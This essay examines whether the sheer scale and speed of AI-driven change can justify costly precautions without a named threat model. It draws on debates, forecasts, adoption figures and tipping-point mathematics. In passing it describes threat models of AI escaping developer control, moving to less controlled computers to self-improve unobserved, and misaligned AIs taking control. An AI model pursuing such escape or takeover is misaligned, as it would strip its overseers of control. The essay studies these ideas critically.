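# Can the Case for AI Precaution Rest on the Scale of Disruption Alone?

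## The argument from scale and the terms it uses

The argument from scale is that AI will change society so much, and so fast, that expensive precautions make sense now, even though nobody can say how the harm would come about. Most other arguments about AI risk depend on how likely a particular scenario is, such as a system escaping its developers or a terrorist using one to design a virus. The argument from scale is attractive because people who disagree about those scenarios might still agree on it.

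A debate from November 2026 shows how that could happen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. They disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, meaning a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the research further. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such a loop will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both thought the gap between their estimates was not huge and said that society needs a plan either way.

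Kokotajlo and Erdil both want a plan, but they disagree about a slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs, meaning systems whose goals differ from the ones people meant to give them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out Kokotajlo's remedy, a verified deal between the United States and China to buy time. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Whether the argument from scale works depends on whether the size and speed of the change, without Kokotajlo's story about misaligned AIs, could persuade someone in Erdil's position to accept a slowdown.

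### Terms

A *threat model* is an explicit account of what would cause a harm, by which steps, and to whom. A family that locks its ground-floor windows because burglars have been climbing through them on their street has a threat model. Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about whether the proposed threat models are any good. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the arguments of the investor Marc Andreessen with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Andreessen dismisses claims without a testable hypothesis as unfalsifiable speculation, while Yudkowsky lays out steps by which an AI system could escape to less tightly controlled computers and then improve itself there unobserved. They disagree partly about what sort of claim counts as evidence. People tired of that dispute have a reason to want an argument that names no mechanism, but Andreessen's objection would apply more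 strongly to such an argument than to Yudkowsky's.

A *structural account* explains how damage would spread through a system and leaves open what would start it. A fire inspector who finds that a row of terraced houses shares one undivided loft can say how a fire would spread without knowing what would start it. The nearest equivalent in AI is what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the accumulative view, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold, with no single decisive event. Kulveit and colleagues have a related account in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that both show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection is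 fair, but it also shows an advantage of structural accounts, which is that they have parts a critic can examine.

People face *deep uncertainty* when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. Someone packing for a trip to an undisclosed place is in this position, unlike a roulette player, who knows the slots and the odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, describes AI in similar terms. It calls the uncertain overall trajectory of AI the fundamental challenge, ahead of any single risk, and its scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration.

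*Tight coupling* means that the parts of a system depend on one another with little slack or delay, so a failure in one quickly reaches others. For example, if a train runs five minutes late, a traveller with four minutes to change trains will miss the connection, while one with an hour will still catch it.

A *precaution* is a step that people take against a serious harm before science has established that harm. Some precautions require little sacrifice, like keeping candles in a drawer in case the power fails. Others require a lot, like selling a house because the valley might flood. For AI, drawing up emergency plans requires little sacrifice, while slowing development requires a lot because it also delays whatever good the technology would do. Almost any argument will justify a small sacrifice, so the test of the argument from scale is whether it can justify a large one.

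### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. AI will change society greatly and fast.
2. Society is tightly coupled, so nobody can bound the effects of that change in advance.
3. The unforeseen effects lean towards harm, or the harmful ones are harder to undo.
4. Those conditions justify costly precaution, even when nobody can state a mechanism or a probability.
5. Some available precaution reduces harms that nobody has named, without creating equal harms of its own.

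Someone could accept premises 1 and 2 and welcome the change, since a vast and unpredictable change might be vastly good. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) likewise separates the question of whether advanced AI will transform society from the later question of whether the transformation will help or hurt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) hold premise 1 without premise 3. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the last century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They argue that people should prepare now because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing that faster progress would be worse than the usual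 kind.

Getting from speed to harm requires a further step, and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* offers one. (AI Impacts is a research group that catalogues arguments about AI; "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster.) Even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. Similarly, very fast change could leave people too little time to choose, and a future they do not choose is likely to be bad by their own standards. This last claim is a version of premise 3. AI Impacts also records the reply that AI may speed up human participation along with everything else.

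Premise 4 is a rule about how to act, so facts about AI alone could not establish it. Premise 5 is easy to overlook. A driver who hears an odd noise from the engine can sensibly ease off the accelerator without knowing what is wrong, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway would be a mistake even if the noise were serious. Whether slowing AI is more like easing off or stopping depends on its other effects.

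### Three published versions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) gives the simplest version of the argument from scale. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact relative to other developments, so it is more likely than they are to alter humanity's long-term course. Other things being equal, developments with large impacts are more worth influencing, and it currently seems possible to influence AI. Therefore AI is especially worth trying to influence. Although the title includes the word "risk", harm is not part of any step, and someone who expected AI to be very beneficial could accept every step as a reason to try to make it more beneficial.

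A shorter wording in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* fills the gap with the claim that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The same page gives two objections. Continuing to produce electricity has an enormous impact compared with stopping, but nobody regards power companies as an existential risk for that reason. And if tiny acts can have huge effects, as in the butterfly effect, the same reasoning implies that people should perhaps never leave the house. The longer page adds that the size of "a development" depends on how much one groups under that name, and that it is unclear which alternative world to compare AI with. It also suggests that a rule of thumb about scale is better for dismissing trivial questions, such as which jam to buy, than for choosing between two causes that are both vaguely big. These objections seem to me to be common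 sense, and they weaken the claim about risk more than the modest conclusion that AI deserves attention.

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who named this argument in 2019, distinguished two versions of it. The weak version is that AI is at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and the strong version is about a more intelligent species. Ben Garfinkel had already pointed out that people might have no feasible way to steer even a very large change. Ngo guessed that a quick transition to AI would be easier to influence because it would concentrate power.

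Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, tries to argue for concern about AI from as few assumptions as possible. Courts, banks and governments need people as working parts. A court cannot serve a summons, for example, without judges or clerks. AI may produce systems that shape the future without human parts. Engineers steadily improve whatever they can tinker with, and they have not been able to tinker with human minds, so systems without human parts could improve at every level over years or decades. Whoever ends up in control, humans will gain power quickly for a period. Flint argues that existential risk has risen with human power over the past ten thousand years, so by default we should expect another quick gain in power to raise it again. Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

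Premise 3 rests entirely on the historical trend, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is hard to name an invention before nuclear weapons that could have wiped out humanity, while many inventions made people more likely to survive a famine or a plague. On that reading, existential risk stayed nearly flat for most of the ten thousand years and rose only at the end. Flint grants that some rapid gains in power have reduced existential risk, and claims only that they increase it by default.

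Flint then argues that nobody is steering. Companies deploy machine learning at about the rate that supply and demand would set, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were also the wisest rate. Flint also observes that "nothing can be done" is a very strong claim, since it requires ruling out every possible action. This is true, but the same reasoning suggests that some of those actions would make things worse, without showing which.

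In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, an undated essay, Lovre objects that arguments about extinction assume far too much, and offers two premises instead. The first is that AI will probably bring more change in a short time than anything since our species began. The second is that rapid and dramatic change is difficult to steer precisely, especially when many powerful parties with different interests are involved. Lovre concludes that the change could possibly be extremely bad for human flourishing. Lovre and Ngo take opposing views of speed, but both could be right, since a fast transition might be easy to steer for the few who hold power and hopeless for everyone else.

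Lovre does not attach a probability to the danger and thinks the possibility should be enough. Lovre therefore wishes for a civilisation that can respond sanely to surprises, with competent governments and AI companies, a deep understanding of the technology, peace and the rule of law.

| Premise | AI Impacts | Flint | Lovre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Great and fast change | Great; speed left out | Stated, as a quick gain in human power | Stated |
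| 2. Tight coupling | Left out | Left out | Left out, though many powerful parties make change hard to steer |
| 3. Lean towards harm | Only in the shorter wording | Stated, from history | Left out; harm is possible |
| 4. Costly precaution without a mechanism | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| 5. A precaution that works | AI looks possible to influence | Some action probably helps | General competence |
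| Conclusion | AI is worth trying to influence | AI deserves concern and a search for remedies | Danger is possible; general competence is desirable |

The row for premise 4 matters most. None of the three versions contains a rule that would justify large sacrifices without a mechanism or a probability, and none concludes that people should make such sacrifices. Anybody who cites them in favour of a slowdown has to take that rule from elsewhere, perhaps from climate policy, where governments acted while scientists still disputed the models.

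More recent writing tends to start from scale and then return to threat models. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) begins with a rapid transformation of society and says it is hard to predict exactly which challenges will follow. Qureshi then names several, including AI systems with their own goals, small groups that seize power, and easier access to bioweapons. Qureshi wants people to prepare even if the chance of a rapid transformation is only 10%. This argument combines a small probability with named dangers, so it does not need premise 4.

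### Two arguments that name a cause

Ngo's strong version also starts from something very large, and people easily confuse it with the argument from scale, but AI Impacts treats it separately in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities, that humans will lose control of the future if something with greater abilities appears, and that AI will be that something. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's short version, chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

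The second-species argument relies on a specific cause, a more capable rival, which critics can dispute. They reply that elephants are much cleverer than moths but don't dominate them, or that humans owe their position more to culture and stored knowledge than to individual intelligence. If those replies succeed, the second-species argument fails. They don't affect the argument from scale, which doesn't rely on a rival, but for the same reason that argument can't use a rival to explain why the change would be bad.

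The other lookalike comes from chess. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) notes that a weak player cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves against a lesser opponent but can predict that Kasparov will win. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, makes the same point with the chess engine Stockfish 17, whose human opponent cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee the result. These examples seem to offer what the argument from scale needs, which is a confident forecast of a bad outcome without any of the steps leading to it.

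But the forecast depends on knowing what the player is trying to do. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but still expects to arrive, because the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. Applied to AI, the chess argument therefore needs a system that steers towards some outcome and a reason to think people would not like that outcome. These two elements begin a threat model, even without any of the intermediate steps. Premises 1 and 2 include neither such a system nor an outcome it steers towards, so they give no comparable ground for predicting where society will end up.

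## What the size of a change shows by itself

Many people who oppose drastic action on AI agree that it will change society greatly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues against drastic policies to control AI, yet in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he describes it as a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. These views are consistent, because a big change could matter to a decision for several reasons. A lot might depend on how it turns out, it might be likely to go badly, or people might still be able to alter the outcome.

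Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a change will leave society either 100 points better off than today or 100 points worse off, on some scale of how well people's lives go. The stakes are the 200 points between the two outcomes, whatever their probabilities. But society gains 80 points on average if the good outcome has a 90% chance, and loses 80 if it has a 10% chance. Now suppose a precaution lowers the result by 5 points in either case. Each percentage point it adds to the chance of the good outcome raises the average by 2 points, so the precaution is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2.5 percentage points. If the stakes were ten times higher, that threshold would fall to a quarter of a percentage point.

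The higher the stakes, the less a precaution has to improve the odds of a good outcome to be worth taking. But high stakes don't make a precaution effective, and if it makes the good outcome less likely, higher stakes make the mistake worse.

Size is also only indirect evidence of high stakes. It measures how much the future will differ from the present, while the stakes depend on how much better some possible futures are than others. If AI completely rearranged daily life but every plausible arrangement were about equally good, the change would be huge and the stakes low. That seems unlikely for something that affects work, war and government at once, so it is reasonable to infer high stakes from size, but much harder to infer harm or influence.

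### The Englishman of 1780

The classic objection about influence comes from *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk by Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance. He was addressing people in effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most useful places to put their money and careers. He thought many of them would find an "AI is a big deal" argument appealing. In this argument, working on AI is a good way to shape the future because the long-term future matters most, technology will make that future very different, and AI stands out among the technologies that will change it.

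Garfinkel accepts much of this, including that AI will very likely be one of the most transformative technologies, but denies that the conclusion follows. The wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity all transformed the world, but it is very hard to think of anything a person could have done early in their development that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today probably couldn't have done much about it.

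The Englishman lacked leverage. For Garfinkel, leverage means finding something that could go either way and will probably have foreseeably good or bad effects far into the future. Importance may be necessary for leverage, but it isn't sufficient. The Englishman would have had trouble on every count. If he had talked one inventor out of building a steam engine, another would probably have built it. And he could hardly have known which changes to aim for, since nobody in 1780 knew that burning coal would warm the climate.

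The objection is weaker over shorter periods. In 1833, within the lifetime of some people alive in 1780, Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills. Reformers didn't need to foresee the twenty-first century to know that this was an improvement. Someone who wants precautions against harm in the next twenty years can therefore accept what Garfinkel says about the distant future and still hope to do some good. But the reformers could point to particular children in particular mills, and the argument from scale leaves out that kind of detail.

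Garfinkel also considers more specific ways that work on AI could make a difference. AI might make war between great powers more likely, early decisions about AI might lock in for centuries, or powerful systems might cause accidents with permanent effects. Garfinkel found none of these cases decisive in 2018. For example, nobody had done enough research to know how worried to be about war, and there are few historical examples of decisions that locked in for very long. Garfinkel still thought AI was a better area to work in than most, because it offered at least plausible routes to influence and very few people were working on them. That judgement depended on the specific routes, each of which is the beginning of a threat model.

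A questioner at the talk suggested that AI is different from steam because it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel replied that the best version of this idea is that people may hand more and more responsibility to machines until they can't take it back. That would be a turning point, but Garfinkel didn't expect it soon, and if it took a thousand years, people today could do little about it. A reader of the transcript suggested that wheels have to be round to work well, but engineers could probably build powerful AI in many different ways, so choices made now might affect which kind the world ends up with. This is a good reason to think that the future of AI isn't fixed, but it isn't a reason to choose one kind of AI over another.

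### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo replies directly to Garfinkel in one parenthesis of *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), a post on his blog, Thinking Complete. He guesses that a quick transition to AI would be easier to influence because it would concentrate power.

Ngo's reply has some merit. A government that wants to influence AI can start with a short list of companies, whereas nobody in 1780 could have regulated industrialisation by negotiating with five mill owners. But this kind of influence belongs mainly to people close to power. In an interview about the future of AI, Rodriguez and Kokotajlo discuss how few such people there might be. Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AI systems, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. He adds that nobody can currently choose the values of those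 minds, because nobody has figured out how to specify them. If that is right, even the people who run the companies might have less influence than Ngo's reply suggests.

The reply also leaves part of Garfinkel's objection unanswered. Concentrated power might make it easier to change the outcome, and perhaps to make the change last, but it doesn't make it easier to tell which changes will look good in a century. The reply depends on a forecast about who will hold power, which Ngo offered only as a personal guess and which is too weak to justify a costly policy.

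Ngo's post also compares AI to nuclear weapons, which seems to help the argument from scale more. Someone who worried about nuclear weapons before they existed could have given at least four reasons: governments might use them deliberately, someone might set them off by accident, the chain reaction might be much larger than expected, or the weapons might destabilise politics. Ngo thinks the overall concern would have been valid even if opponents of the bomb had disagreed about all of this. But people measure the size of a bomb by how much it destroys, so harm is part of the measurement. Because they measure the size of AI by how much it can do, which includes curing diseases, someone who worries about AI has to argue for the harm separately.

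### The forecast inside premise 1

If premise 1 is only that AI will change society greatly, Narayanan and Kokotajlo can both accept it, so it mostly avoids contested predictions. But they expect very different changes. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by members of both camps published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out their differences. Kokotajlo and two co-authors expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly to the point of nanofactories and Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar collectors around a star). Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth, much like the growth earlier innovations brought.

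A change that takes forty years gives people time to notice problems and fix some of them. The argument from scale justifies haste only if the change is faster, and the two camps disagree about whether it will be. So premise 1 does contain a contested forecast, namely that the change will be fast.

People can also forecast the technology well but get its social effects wrong. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the years up to 2026. In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe his technical predictions as eerily accurate but his predictions about society as mostly wrong, even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster is a small sample, but the example gives some support to the claim in premise 2 that nobody can bound the effects of AI in advance. It is also a reason to be careful about treating a great social change as already settled.

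### What people have measured so far

Mathematics is the clearest case of a large, fast change that has already happened. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the highest count for any year was four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

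The work has also become cheap. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. It estimates, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples to conjectures, so the model was mostly producing general proofs.

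Mathematicians felt the change at once. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what they wrote in the first days. Tim Santens expected mathematics as a research discipline to need a massive transformation. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems.

Even though the change in mathematics is large, fast and easy to count, its size doesn't settle whether to welcome it. djbinder compares mathematicians to professional Go players, who lost to machines but can keep competing with one another because Go is a contest between people. Mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. That could make the loss harder for mathematicians, who can't go back to working on the same open problem, but it also means everyone else keeps the benefit.

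The American job market looks much calmer. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) reports an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Hiring had stalled, but 6,000 jobs is a tiny share of the country's total of about 160 million.

A low unemployment rate could hide changes in particular kinds of work. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than job losses, and they name AI as a possible cause.

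The gap is about 1% of American jobs, which is large enough to matter to graduates looking for office work. But its size depends on how researchers extend the old trend, which the pandemic disturbed in several ways. The decline began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and far less capable than the systems of 2026, so AI can hardly explain its start. AI could explain more of the later decline. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare similar jobs that differ mainly in how much of the work AI can do.

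### How fast AI spreads

Developments in mathematics and the job market could both be early signs of the same larger change, or they could show that a technology can advance very quickly without changing most people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for something close to the second view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, often along with new laws, habits and ways of running a firm. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with programming. Companies first built language models and then AI code editors, individuals began to make simple apps with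 these editors, and the last stage is extreme personalisation.

A change that is fast at one stage can be slow at the next. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they had redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, draws the same lesson from electricity and computers, but adds that AI could bring an unusually profound change if it eventually replaces human labour in most domains.

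Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 ways institutions use predictions to make decisions about people, such as predictions of who is likely to reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic shows why hospitals are cautious. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting diagnoses doctors had already made.

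In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo's colleagues reply that this evidence comes from the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will determine the speed. Doctors, for example, asked ChatGPT about their patients instead of waiting for their hospitals to buy a better sepsis tool. Surveys do show that many people use AI. Most organisations also used it in 2025, according to a Stanford AI Index figure cited in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026).

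| Who | Share | What the figure counts | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, August 2024 | 40% | Use of generative AI | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors | 76% | Use of ChatGPT for clinical decisions | AI Futures Project |
| Legal professionals, 2024 | 79%, up from 19% in one year | Adoption of AI | AI Futures Project |
| Programmers | 62% | Use of AI to help write code | AI Futures Project |
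| US government employees | 51% | Use daily or several times a week | AI Futures Project |
| Organisations, 2025 | 88% | Adoption of AI | International Business Times |

Only the figure for government employees includes how often people use AI, and frequency makes a big difference. The 40% of American adults who used generative AI in August 2024 did so for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their newsletter that almost a year after OpenAI first released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

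Hours of use are an imperfect measure too. The AI Futures Project points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed shopping. A government official could get a bad tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. The project cares most about use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company is lightly regulated and can use its newest model for its own research straight away. If the research then speeds up enough, the company might develop systems that help it get past the obstacles that slow everyone else down.

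The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. An unemployment rate of 4.0%, in a year when AI resolved dozens of famous problems, is about what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The 88% figure does little to settle the dispute, because an organisation could count as an adopter even if its staff hardly use AI. What happened in mathematics supports the AI Futures Project's view, because one company changed the field within days without waiting for universities to reorganise. But mathematics is a special case, since people can check a proof without running an experiment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They also discuss medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years.

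AI research is the most important case, because the AI Futures account depends on AI companies speeding up their own work. Narayanan told the machine-learning researchers at the July conference that their field had faced the question of how to adapt to AI before most others. Yet when Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is evidence against an imminent feedback loop, but only for the models tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

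Narayanan says that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. That is a large concession, and it creates a problem for the argument from scale. The argument was meant to avoid relying on disputed scenarios such as the intelligence explosion, but that scenario is the main reason to expect AI to transform the whole economy within a few years.

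A defender could drop the claim that the change will be fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a transformation could be slow and still be categorically different from those brought by earlier technologies. That is possible, but a slow transformation leaves more time to watch and correct, so it gives less reason to take burdensome precautions now. A defender could also claim only that change will be fast in a few places, such as AI companies, ministries and armies. This is easier to believe than a sudden change everywhere, but whether it threatens everybody else depends on how closely the rest of society is connected to those places.

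## How a tightly coupled system responds to fast change

Mathematicians, ecologists and sociologists have studied how trouble spreads through connected systems, from food webs to nuclear power stations, and when those systems fail to adjust in time. Their models explain these outcomes by the structure of the system, so the argument from scale can use them without naming a cause.

### Changes too fast to follow

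Besides the level that most people think of as a breaking point, some systems also have a limit on speed. A shelf that holds 40 kilograms gives way at 41, however gently somebody adds the last book. A toddler holding a parent's hand, by contrast, can walk the whole length of a street but will fall over if the parent runs the same distance.

This is *rate-induced tipping*, in which a system loses its stable state because conditions change too fast, though it could have followed the same change made slowly. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish it from two more familiar ways to tip. Conditions can pass a level at which the stable state disappears, or random jolts can knock the system out of that state. One of their models of rate-induced tipping has only two lines:

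dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

dλ/dt = r

Here x is the state of the system, λ stands for outside conditions, and r is how fast those conditions change. The constant μ sets how fast a change the system can follow. Suppose μ is 1.

The sum x + λ measures how far the system has fallen behind its conditions. While conditions stay constant, the system rests where the sum is −1. If the sum rises above −1 but stays below +1, x falls until the sum returns to −1. If the sum passes +1, x rises and keeps rising.

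When λ rises, x has to fall equally fast for the system to keep up. But a square is never negative, so the first line of the model never drops below −1, and x can never fall faster than 1 unit per unit of time. A system that starts at its stable state can therefore follow any change up to the critical rate of 1.

Suppose λ rises at a rate of 0.5. The sum rises from −1 and levels off at about −0.71, where x falls as fast as λ rises. The system never tips, whether λ rises by ten units in total or by ten million.

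At a rate of 2, x cannot keep up. The sum climbs from −1 to +1 in π/2 (about 1.57) units of time, while λ rises by π (about 3.14). The system recovers if λ stops after rising by 3, but tips if λ rises by more than π. Similarly, a parent who runs for two steps and then stops will probably not pull the toddler over.

For any rate above 1, the system tips once the total shift passes 2r/√(r − 1) × arctan(1/√(r − 1)). A few values show the pattern:

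| Rate of change | Total shift beyond which the system tips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never tips |
| 1 | Never tips |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 2.15 |
| Instant jump | 2 |

A change is therefore dangerous in this model only if it is both fast and at least 2 units in size. A defender of the argument from scale can use the model only by claiming that AI will bring such a change. A critic can't dismiss the danger by citing equally large changes that society absorbed over a century.

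Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, found a similar pattern in models of grazing animals, an ocean current and a power grid. They also describe a real example from the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany. Grid managers had prepared for a surge in demand after the match, but they did not foresee extra time and penalties. When the match ended, demand rose so quickly that controllers had too little time to react, and England came close to a blackout. Ritchie and colleagues think the problem was the speed of the rise, since the managers had planned for the peak.

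These models suggest two risks in waiting to see. First, the boundary between recovery and runaway change can be sharp. In a simple climate model that Ashwin and colleagues tested, the temperature recovered when conditions changed at a rate of 0.18 a year and ran away at 0.19. A society that has coped with every acceleration so far could be close to its limit without showing it. Second, warning methods may fail. Scientists can sometimes detect a slow approach to a critical level because the system's fluctuations change as it gets closer. Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to assume that this method works in general for rate-induced tipping, although it might when conditions change at a steady rate.

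In these models, stopping can also be risky. Ritchie and colleagues show that a system can tip when people reverse a change too quickly. If hospitals had spent ten years reorganising around AI, for instance, an overnight ban could do more damage than one phased in over several years.

But the new state doesn't have to be worse, because nothing in the equations makes the stable state better than whatever comes after it. Ritchie and colleagues mention that a poor country can tip into prosperity. Rate-induced tipping therefore supports the idea that fast change can be abrupt and hard to undo, but not the rest of premise 3.

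A society is also far more complex than a single equation. Ritchie and colleagues say that their models show the kinds of behaviour that can occur, and that predictions would need more realistic ones. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, a 2023 paper on systems of many species, points out that earlier studies covered only systems with a few variables. A complicated system may not even have a single critical rate. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes cases in which a faster change only makes tipping more probable.

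### Connections that make a system unstable

Rate-induced tipping starts with a change outside the system. Connections inside a system can also make it unstable while outside conditions hold still. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May worked out when this happens. Many ecologists then believed that ecosystems became more stable as they gained species and links. May imagined a set of species that would each recover from a disturbance if left alone, and then linked pairs of them at random. As Allesina and Tang explain in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011), a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable only if

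σ√(SC) < 1

S is the number of species, C is the share of species pairs that are linked, and σ is the typical strength of a link relative to how fast a single species recovers. A system is stable if small disturbances die away instead of growing.

In a system of 100 species with links of strength 0.3, the formula gives 0.95 if 10% of pairs are linked, and the system is stable. If 20% are linked, it gives 1.34, and the system is unstable. Each species is as robust as before, so the extra links alone cause the instability. Predicting it doesn't require knowing which species will start it.

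A system can grow and stay stable if its parts also recover faster. Under the version of the stability condition in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026), each part must recover twice as fast if the system has four times as many parts.

Rainforests and coral reefs have a great many species and have lasted a long time. They can do so despite May's result because their links are not random. In *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found that May's measure of complexity explained only 4% of the differences in their stability. The real food webs had many weak links and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced this pattern with a more even spread of strengths, the complex webs became less stable, and complexity explained 64% of the differences.

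Stability also depends on whether linked species help or harm each other. More rabbits lead to more foxes, but more foxes lead to fewer rabbits, so a change in either number tends to correct itself. Allesina and Tang calculated that if every link is between a predator and its prey, the limit in May's condition rises from 1 to about 2.75. If the links are instead a random mix of pairs that help each other and pairs that compete, the limit falls to about 0.61. The network with 20% of its pairs linked would therefore be stable if all its links were between predators and prey, and the sparser network would be unstable if its links were the random mix.

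Economies have some links that dampen shocks and others that amplify them. If flour becomes expensive, bakers buy less of it, which brings the price back down. But if a bank sells shares to raise cash, their price falls, and other banks that own the same shares lose money and may have to sell too. AI could add links of either kind. A shop could use AI to spot and correct shortages sooner, but a thousand investment funds that use the same AI model might all sell on the same morning.

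So besides showing that AI will make society more connected, somebody has to find out which parts it connects, how strongly, and whether the links correct a disturbance or amplify it. Ecologists find this hard even though they can count the animals they study. Jacquet and colleagues found that an abundance of weak links stabilised real food webs, but Allesina and Tang calculated that many weak links should make a network of predators and prey less stable.

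Grouping species can also help keep a system stable. In one of May's examples, almost no random system of 12 species is stable when 15% of the pairs are linked, but 35% of systems are stable when the same links join species only within three separate groups of four. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) suggests that ecologists still care about May's result because it directs attention to the structures that keep real systems stable.

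A defender of the argument from scale could reply that those structures emerged over a very long time. Unstable food webs fell apart, and ecologists study the ones that survived. New links between AI systems, banks and hospitals will not have gone through the same test. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, and the faster people add the links, the stronger it is. But people, unlike evolution, can examine a dangerous arrangement beforehand and choose a different one.

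### Accidents nobody could have foreseen

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station began with a minor defect in a cooling system. The economist John Kay recounts that several unrelated faults then kept the backup systems from working as intended. This led to a hydrogen explosion and a minor release of radioactive material, but the containment building prevented anything much worse.

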